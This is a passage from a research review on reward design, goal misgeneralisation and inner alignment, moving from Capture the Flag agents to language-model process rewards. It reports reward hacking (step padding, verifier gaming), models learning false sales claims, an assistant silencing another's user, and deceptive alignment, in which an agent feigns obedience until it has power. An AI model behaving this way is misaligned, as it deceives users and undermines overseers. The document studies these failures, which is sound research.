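internal reward = own payoff − a × (amount by which the other player is ahead) − b × (amount by which one is ahead oneself).

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a lone defector's 5 points turn into 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and the exploited cooperator's 0 turns into −5:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | −5 |
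| Defect | 2.5 | 1 |

Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection, because defecting is still the best response to a partner who defects. An agent does better by cooperating only if its partner cooperates more than 92% of the time. Agents that start by acting randomly would therefore probably learn to defect, even though both have a reward that makes cooperation stable.

An outer loop can also search for such rewards, as in 2019 work on evolved motivations by Wang, Hughes and colleagues. The payoffs may explain why selection at more than one level helped. When an altruist plays a defector, the defector scores 5 and the altruist 0, so selection between individuals favours the defector. If selection compares pairs, two altruists score 6 together and two defectors score 2, so the altruistic reward spreads, though the result depends on who plays with whom.

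*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) describes agents that learn to reward one another. Suppose each player gives the other 2.5 from its own score for cooperating. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does. If the other cooperates, it brings 3 + 2.5 instead of 5, and if the other defects, it brings 2.5 instead of 1. When both cooperate, the transfers cancel out and each player ends up with 3.

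But a self-interested player could do better. Suppose Alice always defects but pays Bob 1.1 when he cooperates, while Bob offers her no payment. Bob earns 1.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so he cooperates. Alice gets 5 − 1.1 = 3.9, more than she would get from mutual cooperation. Both players are better off than under mutual defection, yet only Bob cooperates. If rewards aren't deducted from the giver's payoff, two agents could also reward each other for useless actions, much like opponents who trade tags.

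Whether this counts as cooperation depends on what the designers want. If they want higher payoffs, the changed game succeeds if it raises payoffs measured in the original game. If they want agents that cooperate with strangers, they also have to test the agents with partners that have different rewards. An agent with a bonus of 3 for every cooperative move would cooperate with anyone, and an ordinary opponent would learn to defect against it every time, leaving the agent with 0 and the opponent with 5 in the original payoffs.

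### Failures among several optimisers

Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, classifies the ways in which an agent that optimises a proxy can end up worse off because of other agents. The last column applies the five types to Capture the Flag:

| Type | What goes wrong | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Agents together push a system into a state where their proxies fail | Both teams trade tags and nobody captures a flag |
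| Coordination failure | Agents with compatible goals get in each other's way | Two teammates race for the same flag and leave their base empty |
| Adversarial optimisation | An opponent exploits a flaw in the victim's proxy | One player offers easy tags as bait while a teammate takes the flag |
| Input spoofing and filtering | An opponent supplies false evidence or hides true evidence | A team loses on purpose to make a bad reward table look good |
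| Goal co-option | An opponent alters the victim's reward or takes over its computer | Someone edits the victim's reward table |

Accidental steering requires no hostility. In one of Manheim's models, each agent's proxy is its own contribution. The true goal rises by the total contribution if that total is within a threshold, and falls by the total if it exceeds the threshold. With four agents and a threshold of 10, contributions of 2 each raise the goal by 8. If each agent contributes 3 instead, the total is 12 and the goal drops to 12 below its starting level, although every agent's proxy has improved. As a real example of runaway interaction, Manheim cites two pricing programs on Amazon that drove the price of a biology book to tens of millions of dollars.

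The classification is useful for finding risks, but its models are deliberately simple and don't show how often each failure occurs. Manheim adds that payments between agents can create or magnify any of the five failures. Alice's payment to Bob is a mild case, since it makes both of them better off. An agent that can influence another's reward could also use that influence to do harm.

*On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* examines the incentive to manipulate human feedback among AI assistants that learn their rewards from people. In its main example, two people each have an assistant that makes vaccines, and they prefer different mixtures of two types. The assistants learn by observing the preferences each person states. One assistant can poison the other assistant's user, who then gives no feedback, so the other assistant never learns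 what to make.

The proposed remedy is to have the first assistant assume that all people want similar things. It can then learn about its user's preferences by watching the other person, which gives it a reason not to interfere. But the assumption may be false, and the benefit fades as the assistant becomes certain of its user's preferences. A commenter adds that an assistant with many people to learn from could silence some of them and lose little information.

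FTW agents had much less of this incentive. Their inner loop counted only rewards within a match, while any effect on an opponent's reward table would appear in later matches. Selection could in principle favour an agent whose play led its rivals to adopt bad tables, but every other agent would benefit from the weaker rivals too. The incentive is stronger for agents that learn to reward one another, because their training explicitly calculates how a reward will change what the recipient learns and favours changes that benefit the giver.

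## Does a trained agent pursue winning or the events it was rewarded for?

Training on a reward changes an agent's network, but it doesn't make that reward the agent's goal. A Capture the Flag agent that received points for captures might end up pursuing captures, victory, or something that coincided with both during training, such as the colour of the enemy's base. We don't know which of these DeepMind's agents pursued. Jaderberg and colleagues ran one relevant test, but its result is consistent with several possible goals. Experiments with simpler games give a better idea of when agents pursue the wrong goal.

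### Inner and outer alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied much of the vocabulary for this problem. The base objective is the criterion used to evaluate a network during training. If the trained network itself searches for plans that score well on some objective, that objective is the mesa-objective ("mesa" is used as the opposite of "meta"). Outer alignment means matching the base objective to what the designers want, and inner alignment means matching the mesa-objective to the base objective.

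Not every network has a mesa-objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do it, and a policy could likewise be a large collection of habits. Hubinger and colleagues therefore also define a behavioural objective, the goal an observer would infer from what the system does. The agent's own goal, meaning what its policy steers towards, is a behavioural objective.

An inner-aligned For The Win (FTW) agent would pursue the events its reward table rewarded. But weak agents copied the networks of stronger ones as well as their tables, so a network that for some reason made its agent favor winning over those events would have tended to spread. Such an agent would be a failure of inner alignment, though its designers would probably welcome it. The agents could therefore have had winning as their goal even without a reward for it.

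### Coins, cheese and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays skilful but pursues the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

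Success rates can hide this failure, because an agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it anyway. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in three kinds of maze:

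| Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Usually chose the gem (89% of 102 cases) |
| Reward for each chest opened, with twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest |

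The keys are the closest parallel to Capture the Flag, because an agent needs a key to open a chest much as it needs to pick up a flag before capturing it. Keys never earned reward, yet the agent came to pursue them, perhaps because they gave it a goal more often than chests did. A reward table that also rewards pick-ups would presumably strengthen this tendency.

An agent's policy and its value function can reflect different goals. In CoinRun, the value function's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and the coin did not noticeably affect them. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right in all 114 cases, away from where its value estimates were highest. In Capture the Flag, Jaderberg and colleagues found that the value function responded to the sight of a flag. Given the CoinRun result, this is weak evidence that the policy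 pursues flags.

Langosco and colleagues also test whether an agent is pursuing a goal at all, by comparing two explanations of its path through a grid. Either it was heading for some square or it was following an arbitrary rule. When an agent walked steadily to the place where the goal used to be, its path was about 8 million times as likely under the first explanation as under the second. When an agent got stuck after starting in a new place, they put the probability that it was pursuing a goal at only 7%. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, so it would not work on five minutes of Quake.

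### How many revealing situations does training need?

The obvious remedy is to include training situations where the intended goal and the wrong one call for different behaviour. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to pursue coins anywhere.

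Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied what happens when such levels, which they call distinguishing, are rarer. Suppose an agent with the wrong goal loses 1 point in each distinguishing level and nothing elsewhere. If 1% of levels are distinguishing, its average loss is 0.01. Training never finds a perfect policy, and if it can end with a policy that averages 0.01 below the best possible score, it may well stop at this agent. The paper proves that this can happen whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the allowed shortfall.

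In experiments with three maze games, standard training produced agents with the wrong goal until enough levels distinguished it from the intended one. The threshold was about 10% of levels in two of the games and about 1% in the third. Selecting agents by their wins has the same problem when the situations that distinguish the two goals are rare.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead let an adversary choose the training levels. The adversary looks for levels where the agent has high regret, meaning its return falls far short of the best possible on that level. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels. With exact regrets, the most flexible version of this method avoided the wrong goal in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. With regrets estimated from the agent's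 own past results, the same version did worse than standard training in the keys game. The agent had rarely done well on the distinguishing levels in that game, so the estimates didn't show how much better it could have done.

An opposing team is only a partial substitute for this adversary, because it tries to lower the agent's return and can also do so by creating situations where no agent could do well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that, for this reason, training against the lowest possible return can still leave an agent with the wrong goal.

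### Goals left over from earlier training

The weight for picking up the flag fell during FTW's training, so the final agent might still pursue something its final table no longer favours. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much of an earlier goal survives. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black diamond in small mazes. Twelve agents had one goal throughout, and 96 switched to a second goal halfway. They then had each agent choose between the two objects in each of 276 different pairs.

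The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often, and these predictions were correct for about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. Agents also kept pursuing features of their first goal after training on the second.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an agent's attraction to an object is the sum of the values it gives to the object's colour and shape. Training raises these values until the goal object reaches a target. Here is a simplified example with a target of 4, where every value starts at 0 and all values change equally fast:

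| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |

After training on the red cross, a black cross is already worth 2 because of its shape. Raising it to 4 takes only 2 more, split between black and cross. The agent therefore ends up valuing black less than it would have without the first stage, and its value for red doesn't change. In the real agents too, old values persisted, shared features became stronger, and those shared features held back the learning of new ones.

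Old goals may persist less in Capture the Flag. The second-stage mazes in this analysis contained only the new goal, so nothing discouraged an agent from pursuing the old one. An FTW agent kept meeting flags, and it would have collected less reward if it still chased them too eagerly after the pick-up weight had fallen. Brown and Young also trained only one agent for each sequence of goals. A version of their model that ignored the order of training predicted choices almost as well, so the order probably mattered less than which goals the agent had met.

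### Capture the Flag without opponents

In one test, Jaderberg and colleagues had two copies of an agent play on unfamiliar indoor maps with no opposing team. For comparison, they trained other agents on this task alone, with a reward of 1 each time an agent picked up or captured a flag.

| Agents | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Quake's scripted players | 14 |
| Population trained on Quake's points | 14 |
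| Learned reward, simpler network | 23 |
| Simpler network, trained only to fetch flags | 30 |
| Full FTW | 37 |
| Full FTW network, trained only to fetch flags | 44 |

The full agent had never played without opponents, but when tested that way it scored 84% as many flags as an agent trained only for that test. Jaderberg and colleagues used the test to measure navigation and cooperation. It is good evidence of both, but ambiguous evidence about the agent's goals.

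The 37 captures made without opponents could come from agents that pursue flags or from agents that pursue victory. The first capture was enough to win, so the other 36 contributed nothing to the result, which suggests that the agents pursue flags. But an agent that pursued victory could also have kept capturing, because in every earlier match opponents could catch up and another capture made winning more likely.

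The gap of 7 flags also doesn't show whether the agent pursues winning or the events it was rewarded for. The full agent may have spent some time guarding its base against opponents who never came, but it could have done so either to win or to avoid the penalty for enemy captures. Or the specialised agents may have had more practice at fetching. An agent with no goal beyond a habit of running between the two bases would also have scored many flags.

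### A test that would tell the goals apart

A better test would use situations in which going for a capture makes winning less likely. Changing the rules so that the team loses a point for each capture wouldn't settle the question, because the agent wouldn't know that the rules had changed. If it kept capturing flags, it might be pursuing either captures or victory under the rules it had learned.

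The ordinary rules already provide suitable situations. Suppose a team leads by one capture shortly before the end of a match, and each side has time for at most one more. An agent can go for the enemy flag or guard its own base, with these hypothetical results:

| | Fetch the flag | Guard the base |
|---|---|---|
| Own team captures | 60% | 0% |
| Opponents capture | 50% | 10% |
| Chance of winning | 80% | 90% |
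| Average reward, at +1 for a capture and −1 for an enemy capture | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Fetching earns more under the reward table, but guarding is more likely to win the match. To find positions like this, researchers could save moments from matches and replay each one many times, making the agent fetch in half the replays and guard in the other half. They would keep the positions where fetching produced more internal reward but guarding won more often, then let the agent choose freely. If it usually fetched, it would be pursuing the rewarded events, and if it usually guarded, it would be trying to win. If it followed neither pattern, habit would be the better explanation.

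The agent must also be able to tell that its team is ahead and that time is short. A method from Jaderberg and colleagues could check this. They trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activity to predict 200 facts about the game, such as whether the agent's teammate had recently been in view. If no classifier could predict the score or the time left, the agent could hardly be choosing to protect a lead.

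The same analysis found single neurons that tracked important facts, including one that was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, cite these neurons as evidence that some policies represent high-level outcomes. By their definition, an agent plans towards internally represented goals only if it also predicts the outcomes of its actions and consistently uses those predictions to bring about the outcomes it favours. How far existing policies do this is, they say, an open question. The flag neuron can't settle whether the agent pursues flags or victory, because it would be equally useful for either goal.

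### Motives that help in almost any match

Competition could also give agents goals that are not listed in any reward table. Some AI safety researchers worry about agents that train for a very long time among rivals in a rich simulated world. Gathering resources and building alliances would help in almost every situation there, whatever the official reward, so training would repeatedly reinforce both.

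Designers might then briefly retrain such an agent for a real job, such as running a company, in which they don't want it to hoard resources for itself. The agent could lose its old motive, or it could keep the motive and work out that obedience is the best way to serve it until the agent has more power. The worry is that the second outcome is more likely, because it takes only one more inference, while the first requires removing a motive that all the earlier training strengthened. Hubinger and colleagues use the term deceptive alignment for this kind of behaviour, in which a capable agent with the wrong objective acts as though it had the right one.

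One proposed remedy is to teach obedience during the long first phase. Humans would give instructions inside the simulated world, and agents would earn large rewards for following them, especially when the instructions conflicted with their other motives. This could fail in the same way as the retraining, because an agent could learn to obey as a means of staying alive and gaining resources. Supporters answer that obedience training would begin a fifth of the way through, so it would have far longer to work than a job introduced in the last 1%. The designers can also write instructions that conflict directly with the old motives, which is much harder to arrange in a real job.

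The reply makes the remedy more plausible, but it doesn't remove the objection. An agent that obeys for strategic reasons would earn the same rewards as one that values obedience for its own sake, however early the training starts. The proposal needs to be tested and may not help much.

In Brown and Young's mazes, goals from early training survived later training, which supports the first half of the worry. The experiment doesn't support the second half, because the agents kept pursuing their old goals openly and nothing required or rewarded concealment. Capture the Flag is also unlikely to produce such motives. Each match starts afresh with random teammates, so an agent can't accumulate resources or allies across matches.

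### Evolution as an analogy

Human evolution is the usual example of a learner that ends up with its own goals. Evolution selects for fitness, roughly the number of descendants, but people don't experience fitness directly. They learn from pleasure and pain and come to care about things such as food and love, and some decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues use the example to show that a selection process can produce minds that don't share its objective, though they don't expect the analogy to survive "intense scrutiny".

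The FTW system fits the analogy better than most machine learning does, because it has two loops:

| Humans | FTW |
|---|---|
| Fitness | Match outcome |
| Pleasure and pain | Internal reward |
| Learning during a lifetime | Inner loop |
| What an adult cares about | The trained agent's own goal |

Unlike children, who don't inherit what their parents learned, a weak FTW agent copied everything a stronger one had learned. Match results could therefore act directly on the agents' learned behaviour, which gave the outer loop more influence over their goals than evolution has over an adult human's.

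In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes objects to a broader use of the comparison. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle as wide a range of intellectual tasks as people can. Byrnes doubts that an automated search will design AGI's learning algorithm from scratch, as evolution designed the brain's. Engineers built aircraft by studying flight rather than by breeding flying machines, and people also invented the well-known learning algorithms. Automated search suits programs that take little compute to run and are too complicated to write by hand, such as image classifiers, whereas learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on fairly simple principles. Byrnes therefore prefers to compare the human genome to the code that engineers write, and a human lifetime to the training run.

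This objection hardly applies to Capture the Flag, because DeepMind's researchers wrote the learning algorithm themselves and the outer loop adjusted 13 weights and some training settings. Byrnes considers that kind of adjustment a plausible part of AGI development. The objection is also about who designs the learner, so it doesn't settle what the learner will pursue. Byrnes expects very difficult inner alignment problems with or without an evolution-like search.

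Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that reward is not what agents aim at. During training, a reward makes the actions that led to it more likely, but this process doesn't require the network to represent the reward or seek it. A reward for picking up a flag could produce an agent that pursues flags and is indifferent to changes in its reward table. On this view, it is a mistake to assume that an agent will seek high reward in every new situation just because training selected for high reward.

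Each FTW agent's network received the agent's previous reward as an input, so it could have learned to use the reward as information, and perhaps to seek it. Researchers could check by switching off training and giving a trained agent false rewards, for example whenever it faced a particular wall. If the agent kept going back to the wall, it would be at least partly pursuing reward itself. If it ignored the false rewards and went for the flag, Turner's description would fit it better.

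### Do rewards that evolve track survival?

Simulations can show what kind of rewards survival selects when nobody decides in advance which events are good. In Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, a population of usually 130 to 150 simulated animals searched for food. Eating gave them energy, and moving used it up. Animals with more energy lived longer and had more offspring. Each animal learned during its life from the reward

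reward = a × food eaten + 0.01 × b × strength of movement,

where a and b were its own inherited weights, each between −10 and 10. A newborn received its parent's weights with small random changes, but started with a random policy. Families could therefore pass on rewards but not skills, which makes this a closer model of biological evolution than FTW.

The weights began near zero. After 300 to 400 generations, the weight for food was almost always positive in all five runs, and mostly above 4. The weight for movement was slightly negative in three runs, as expected, since movement uses energy. In the other two it was strongly positive, which rewarded those animals for wasting energy.

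Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a reward for movement gets newborns to explore before they have found any food, although it may hinder them once they can forage. If so, the reward reflected what helps a beginner learn rather than what keeps an adult alive. FTW's outer loop could lower such a reward later in training, but these animals kept the same reward weights for life.

The results also depended on how hard it was to survive. In a smaller world with denser food, animals lived for about 121,000 steps on average, compared with 6,300 in the standard world, and neither weight evolved much. When the food kept moving from corner to corner, the weight for movement was mostly negative in all five runs. When the researchers added a second food with a fifth of the energy, the weight for it was less stable than the weight for normal food. Selection thus produced sensible rewards for things that strongly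 affected survival, but did so much less reliably for other things.

Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, reports that a simulated population corrected a harmful reward. The creatures lived in a three-dimensional world with plants to eat, energy costs and limited lifespans. They gave up a harmful behaviour that their rewards had at first encouraged, did more of what helped them, and responded appropriately to new kinds of object.

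This is encouraging, but survival explains only part of it. Bailey's creatures inherit each reward weight from their mother, along with an expectation of how much reward it should bring. The mother adjusts both based on her own experience before passing them on, whereas FTW's mutations were random.

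## Do language models trained in competition have the same problem?

Language models trained by reinforcement learning can also have internal rewards that come apart from the final result. Competition adds another difficulty, because the message or move that wins may not be what the designers wanted. The parts correspond roughly as follows:

| Capture the Flag | Language model training |
|---|---|
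| A five-minute match | A long solution, conversation or task with tools |
| Win, draw or loss | A final verdict, such as whether the answer is correct |
| Table of event rewards | A learned score for each step, often called a process reward |
| Outer loop | Retraining the scorer on new verdicts |

### Step scores from final verdicts

To score each step of a solution, designers could pay people to mark it, or have the model continue several times from that step and count how often it succeeds. With eight continuations from each of ten steps, the second method needs 80 extra samples per question. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, showed how to get step scores from final verdicts alone.

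Their method compares two language models, a fixed reference and a scorer that training adjusts. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the reward for each token is

reward = β × ln(scorer's probability of the token / reference's probability of the token),

where β is a constant that sets the scale. The rewards for a whole response add up to a total R. Training treats 1/(1 + e^(−R)) as the probability that the response is correct, and adjusts the scorer so that this probability agrees better with the verdict.

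Here is an example with β = 1 and three whole steps in place of tokens:

| Step | Reference | Scorer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the equation | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.47 |
| Simplify it | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.69 |
| State the answer | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Total | | | 0.47 |

A total of 0.47 corresponds to a 62% chance that the answer is correct. Training raises the total if the answer is correct and lowers it if the answer is wrong.

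Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total is a kind of value estimate, based on how the reference model might continue from that point. Each step's reward is the change in this estimate, which resembles potential-based shaping except that the running total ends at R, and the shaping theorem requires a final potential of zero. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't apply, and a wrong answer earns extra reward if the scorer gives it a high score.

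### How much the step scores helped

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses these scores in a training method called PRIME. In each round, the policy writes four answers to each question and an automatic checker marks them. The scorer trains on the marks, while the policy trains on both the marks and the step rewards. The final result therefore stays in the inner loop, unlike in Capture the Flag.

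They tested a model with 7 billion parameters on seven sets of maths and programming problems:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.8 |
| Verdicts only, 240 steps | 36.9 |
| PRIME, 240 steps | 41.0 |
| PRIME, 592 steps | 43.9 |

The fair comparison is at 240 steps, where verdicts alone account for about two-thirds of the improvement. PRIME also needed only 40% as many steps to reach the same success rate in training. But its average was 36.8 after 80 steps and 36.5 after 160 before jumping to 41.0, so a four-point gap in one comparison could be partly noise.

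When Cui and colleagues froze a scorer they had trained in advance, it became steadily worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones as the policy changed. Scorers that trained on the policy's latest answers became more accurate.

A more basic weakness is that the verdict constrains only the total. Reordering the three rewards in the example would leave the total at 0.47, and the scorer would fit the verdict equally well. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead train the scorer to predict the verdict from every partial solution. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, this raised a standard measure of how well the scorer locates mistakes from 25.4 to 39.1 out of 100. The policy improved less, averaging 16.3% on reasoning problems, compared with 14.0% when trained with an older type of implicit reward.

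### From single answers to conversations

Scores for single tokens are especially noisy in long conversations, so newer methods score whole turns or actions. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces iStar, which trains its scorer to rate more successful attempts at a task above less successful ones. In a simulated online shop, agents trained with iStar bought a suitable product 86.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for PRIME and 77.4% for the same learning algorithm when it rewarded only final results.

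iStar also improved social conversations in which two language models had private goals. Goal completion rose by up to 14% when the trained model talked to a copy of itself and by up to 48% when it talked to GPT-4o. This is closer to a multi-agent game, but the "match outcome" was GPT-4o's own rating of the conversation, which a model could learn to please.

The most recent multi-turn version of implicit rewards discussed here is from March 2026. In *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) add up the token rewards in each turn. A second version uses these sums to divide the final result among the turns:

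reward for turn k = final result × e^(Rₖ/η) / (sum of e^(Rⱼ/η) over all turns j),

where Rₖ is the sum for turn k and η controls how evenly the method divides the credit. If three turns have sums of 2, 1 and 0, η is 1 and the final result is 1, the turns receive about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the final result is 0, they all receive nothing. The scorer can still credit the wrong turn, but it can't make a failed conversation profitable.

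Wang and colleagues report better results in maths tutoring, document writing and medical advice than with final verdicts alone or with PRIME. A fixed language model simulated the users, so the trained model was the only one learning.

Two later methods change how training assigns credit without training a separate step scorer. *TRACE* (2026) credits each tool use by how much it changes the estimated value of the attempt, and keeps the final checker as an anchor. *C3* (Jian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the credit that bad steps receive when the attempt succeeds. Adding the same information as an ordinary reward for each turn did not consistently help, so how training uses a step signal can matter as much as the signal itself.

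### How models exploit step scores

Some language models have learned to add unnecessary steps for reward, much like an agent stepping on and off a waypoint. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a reward that weighted the average step score at 40% and a verdict on the whole solution at 60%. The model began to split its work into more steps. It used 19 steps on one problem early in training and 39 on the same problem later, spreading simple additions over several lines.

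Adding trivial steps can raise the average score without improving the solution. If four of five steps score 1 and the other scores 0, the average is 0.8. Adding five trivial steps that each score 1 raises it to 0.9. Another reward in the same work led the model to put its entire solution into a single step.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar failure in a model that wrote critiques and earned reward when they resembled human ones. Late in training, the model repeated the same critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

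One remedy is to score a solution by its worst step. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a method called PURE that does this because adding up imperfect step scores lets a model gain reward from steps that the scorer overrates. Adding easy steps can't raise the minimum score. A model could still benefit from writing fewer steps, though, since each one is another chance of a low score.

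Step rewards can work well when accurate. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares flawed step checkers with an exact one on a task where a model explains decisions by citing the features responsible. With the exact checker, the average score on new cases rose from 0.73 to 0.87 over two runs. With a flawed checker, one model learned to cite eight features when only three mattered, which made it easy to include the right ones.

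### Self-play with only a win or a loss

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models without step scores. One model played both sides of tic-tac-toe, a small poker game and a negotiation game. Each player received 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and each of its turns received credit from that result, with no discount. Training lasted 400 steps.

The purpose was to improve general reasoning, which the researchers measured on eight sets of maths, science and general knowledge questions:

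| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 49.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 61.8 |

The 4-billion-parameter base model improved more than a copy that reached 39.7 after being trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model. But the last two models in the table, which had already been trained to follow instructions or to reason, gained much less. Some of the base models' improvement may therefore come from learning to use abilities they already had.

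The game results suggest the same. The 4-billion-parameter model's average win rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash across six games rose from 18.7% to 59.5%, but an ordinary instruction-tuned model averaged 57.6% without this training.

Sparse rewards were enough here partly because the games were short. A player makes at most five moves in tic-tac-toe, compared with 4,500 in a Capture the Flag match. Each move is also text, and the model can already write text and read the rules, whereas an agent that starts from random button presses first has to learn how to move around.

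Pretraining also makes success common enough to learn from. PRIME compares four answers to the same question, and if all four are correct or all four are wrong, the verdicts give it nothing to compare. The chance of this depends on how often the model succeeds:

| Success rate per answer | Chance that all four verdicts agree |
|---|---|
| 1% | 96% |
| 20% | 41% |
| 50% | 13% |

Self-play also gives a weak model wins to learn from. The 4-billion-parameter base model initially did worse against Gemini at tic-tac-toe and poker than random moves did, but when it plays itself, one side wins every game that isn't a draw. In SPIRAL, the current model won 51% to 52% of its games against a slightly older version throughout training. A copy trained against a fixed Gemini model raised its win rate from 0% to 62.5%, but improved less on the reasoning tests than the self-play model did.

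Pretraining doesn't always solve the problem. A model already fine-tuned for the feature-citing task got no learning signal in 137 of 150 steps when trained on final results alone, and its true score drifted from 0.73 to 0.71.

SPIRAL also had to correct for advantages such as the first player's in tic-tac-toe, so Liu and colleagues subtracted the average result for each role in each game. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, a first player who wins 60% of games and loses the rest averages 0.2, so a win counts as 0.8 and a loss as −1.2. Without this adjustment, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on the reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. The games rewarded winning and did not directly reward the reasoning that the researchers wanted.

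### When winning is the wrong target

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested this gap between winning and the intended objective more directly. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions, and 20 people simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. They then trained each model on the more popular version. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

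In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's reasons. The table shows results for this method, with harmful content as judged by GPT-4o:

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained model | Type of harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
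| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. If buyers prefer that pitch, an internal reward that predicted their choices perfectly would reinforce the false claim. Making the internal reward more accurate can't fix this, because the error is in what counts as winning. Training on the audience's reasons gave the model a more detailed signal and helped it win somewhat more often, but on average it became about as harmful as with the simpler method.

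The evidence for a general trade-off is mixed. The paper's abstract reports a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, which is the increase from 1.7% to 4.8% in the table. Disinformation fell for the other model. Qwen's misrepresentation rose even though its sales barely improved, so at least some of the harm was not the price of winning. (For sales and elections, the abstract also pairs gains and harms from different training runs.)

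El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of personal biographies. Misrepresentation still rose by an average of 18% and populist language by 19%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 6%.

The sales gain carried over to people. In 925 comparisons, human participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch 56.2% of the time, close to its win rate with simulated buyers. This supports using the simulation to measure persuasion, but the participants saw only the pitches, while real customers can return a product if they discover it isn't silicone.

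The experiment also compares trained models with untrained ones, so some of the harm could come from further training of any kind. Training another copy on versions chosen at random would show how much of the harm came from competition.

### When the easier reward takes over

Designers might respond by adding a second reward, for honesty or some other quality, but combining rewards creates its own problem. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with maths and programming tasks. In one experiment, a model received one reward for a correct answer and another for a response under 200 tokens. When asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, which is 4, the model answered "1" in eight tokens.

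Their theoretical example explains why. A model can either guess briefly or work carefully:

| | Guess | Work carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being correct | 10% | 91% |
| Chance of being short | 100% | 10% |
| Average sum of the two rewards | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Average if brevity counts only when correct | 0.20 | 1.01 |

In the last row, every short careful answer is also correct. Training on the sum favours guessing, even if the model is initially more likely to work carefully. Li and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the rule treats the two rewards equally and the secondary reward is easier to get reliably.

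Lowering the weight for brevity only partly solves the problem. In this example, halving it would give careful work a higher average than guessing (0.96 against 0.60). But if careful work succeeded only 37% of the time, its average would be 0.42, and guessing would again score higher. In the experiments, lower weights delayed the collapse without preventing it, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another.

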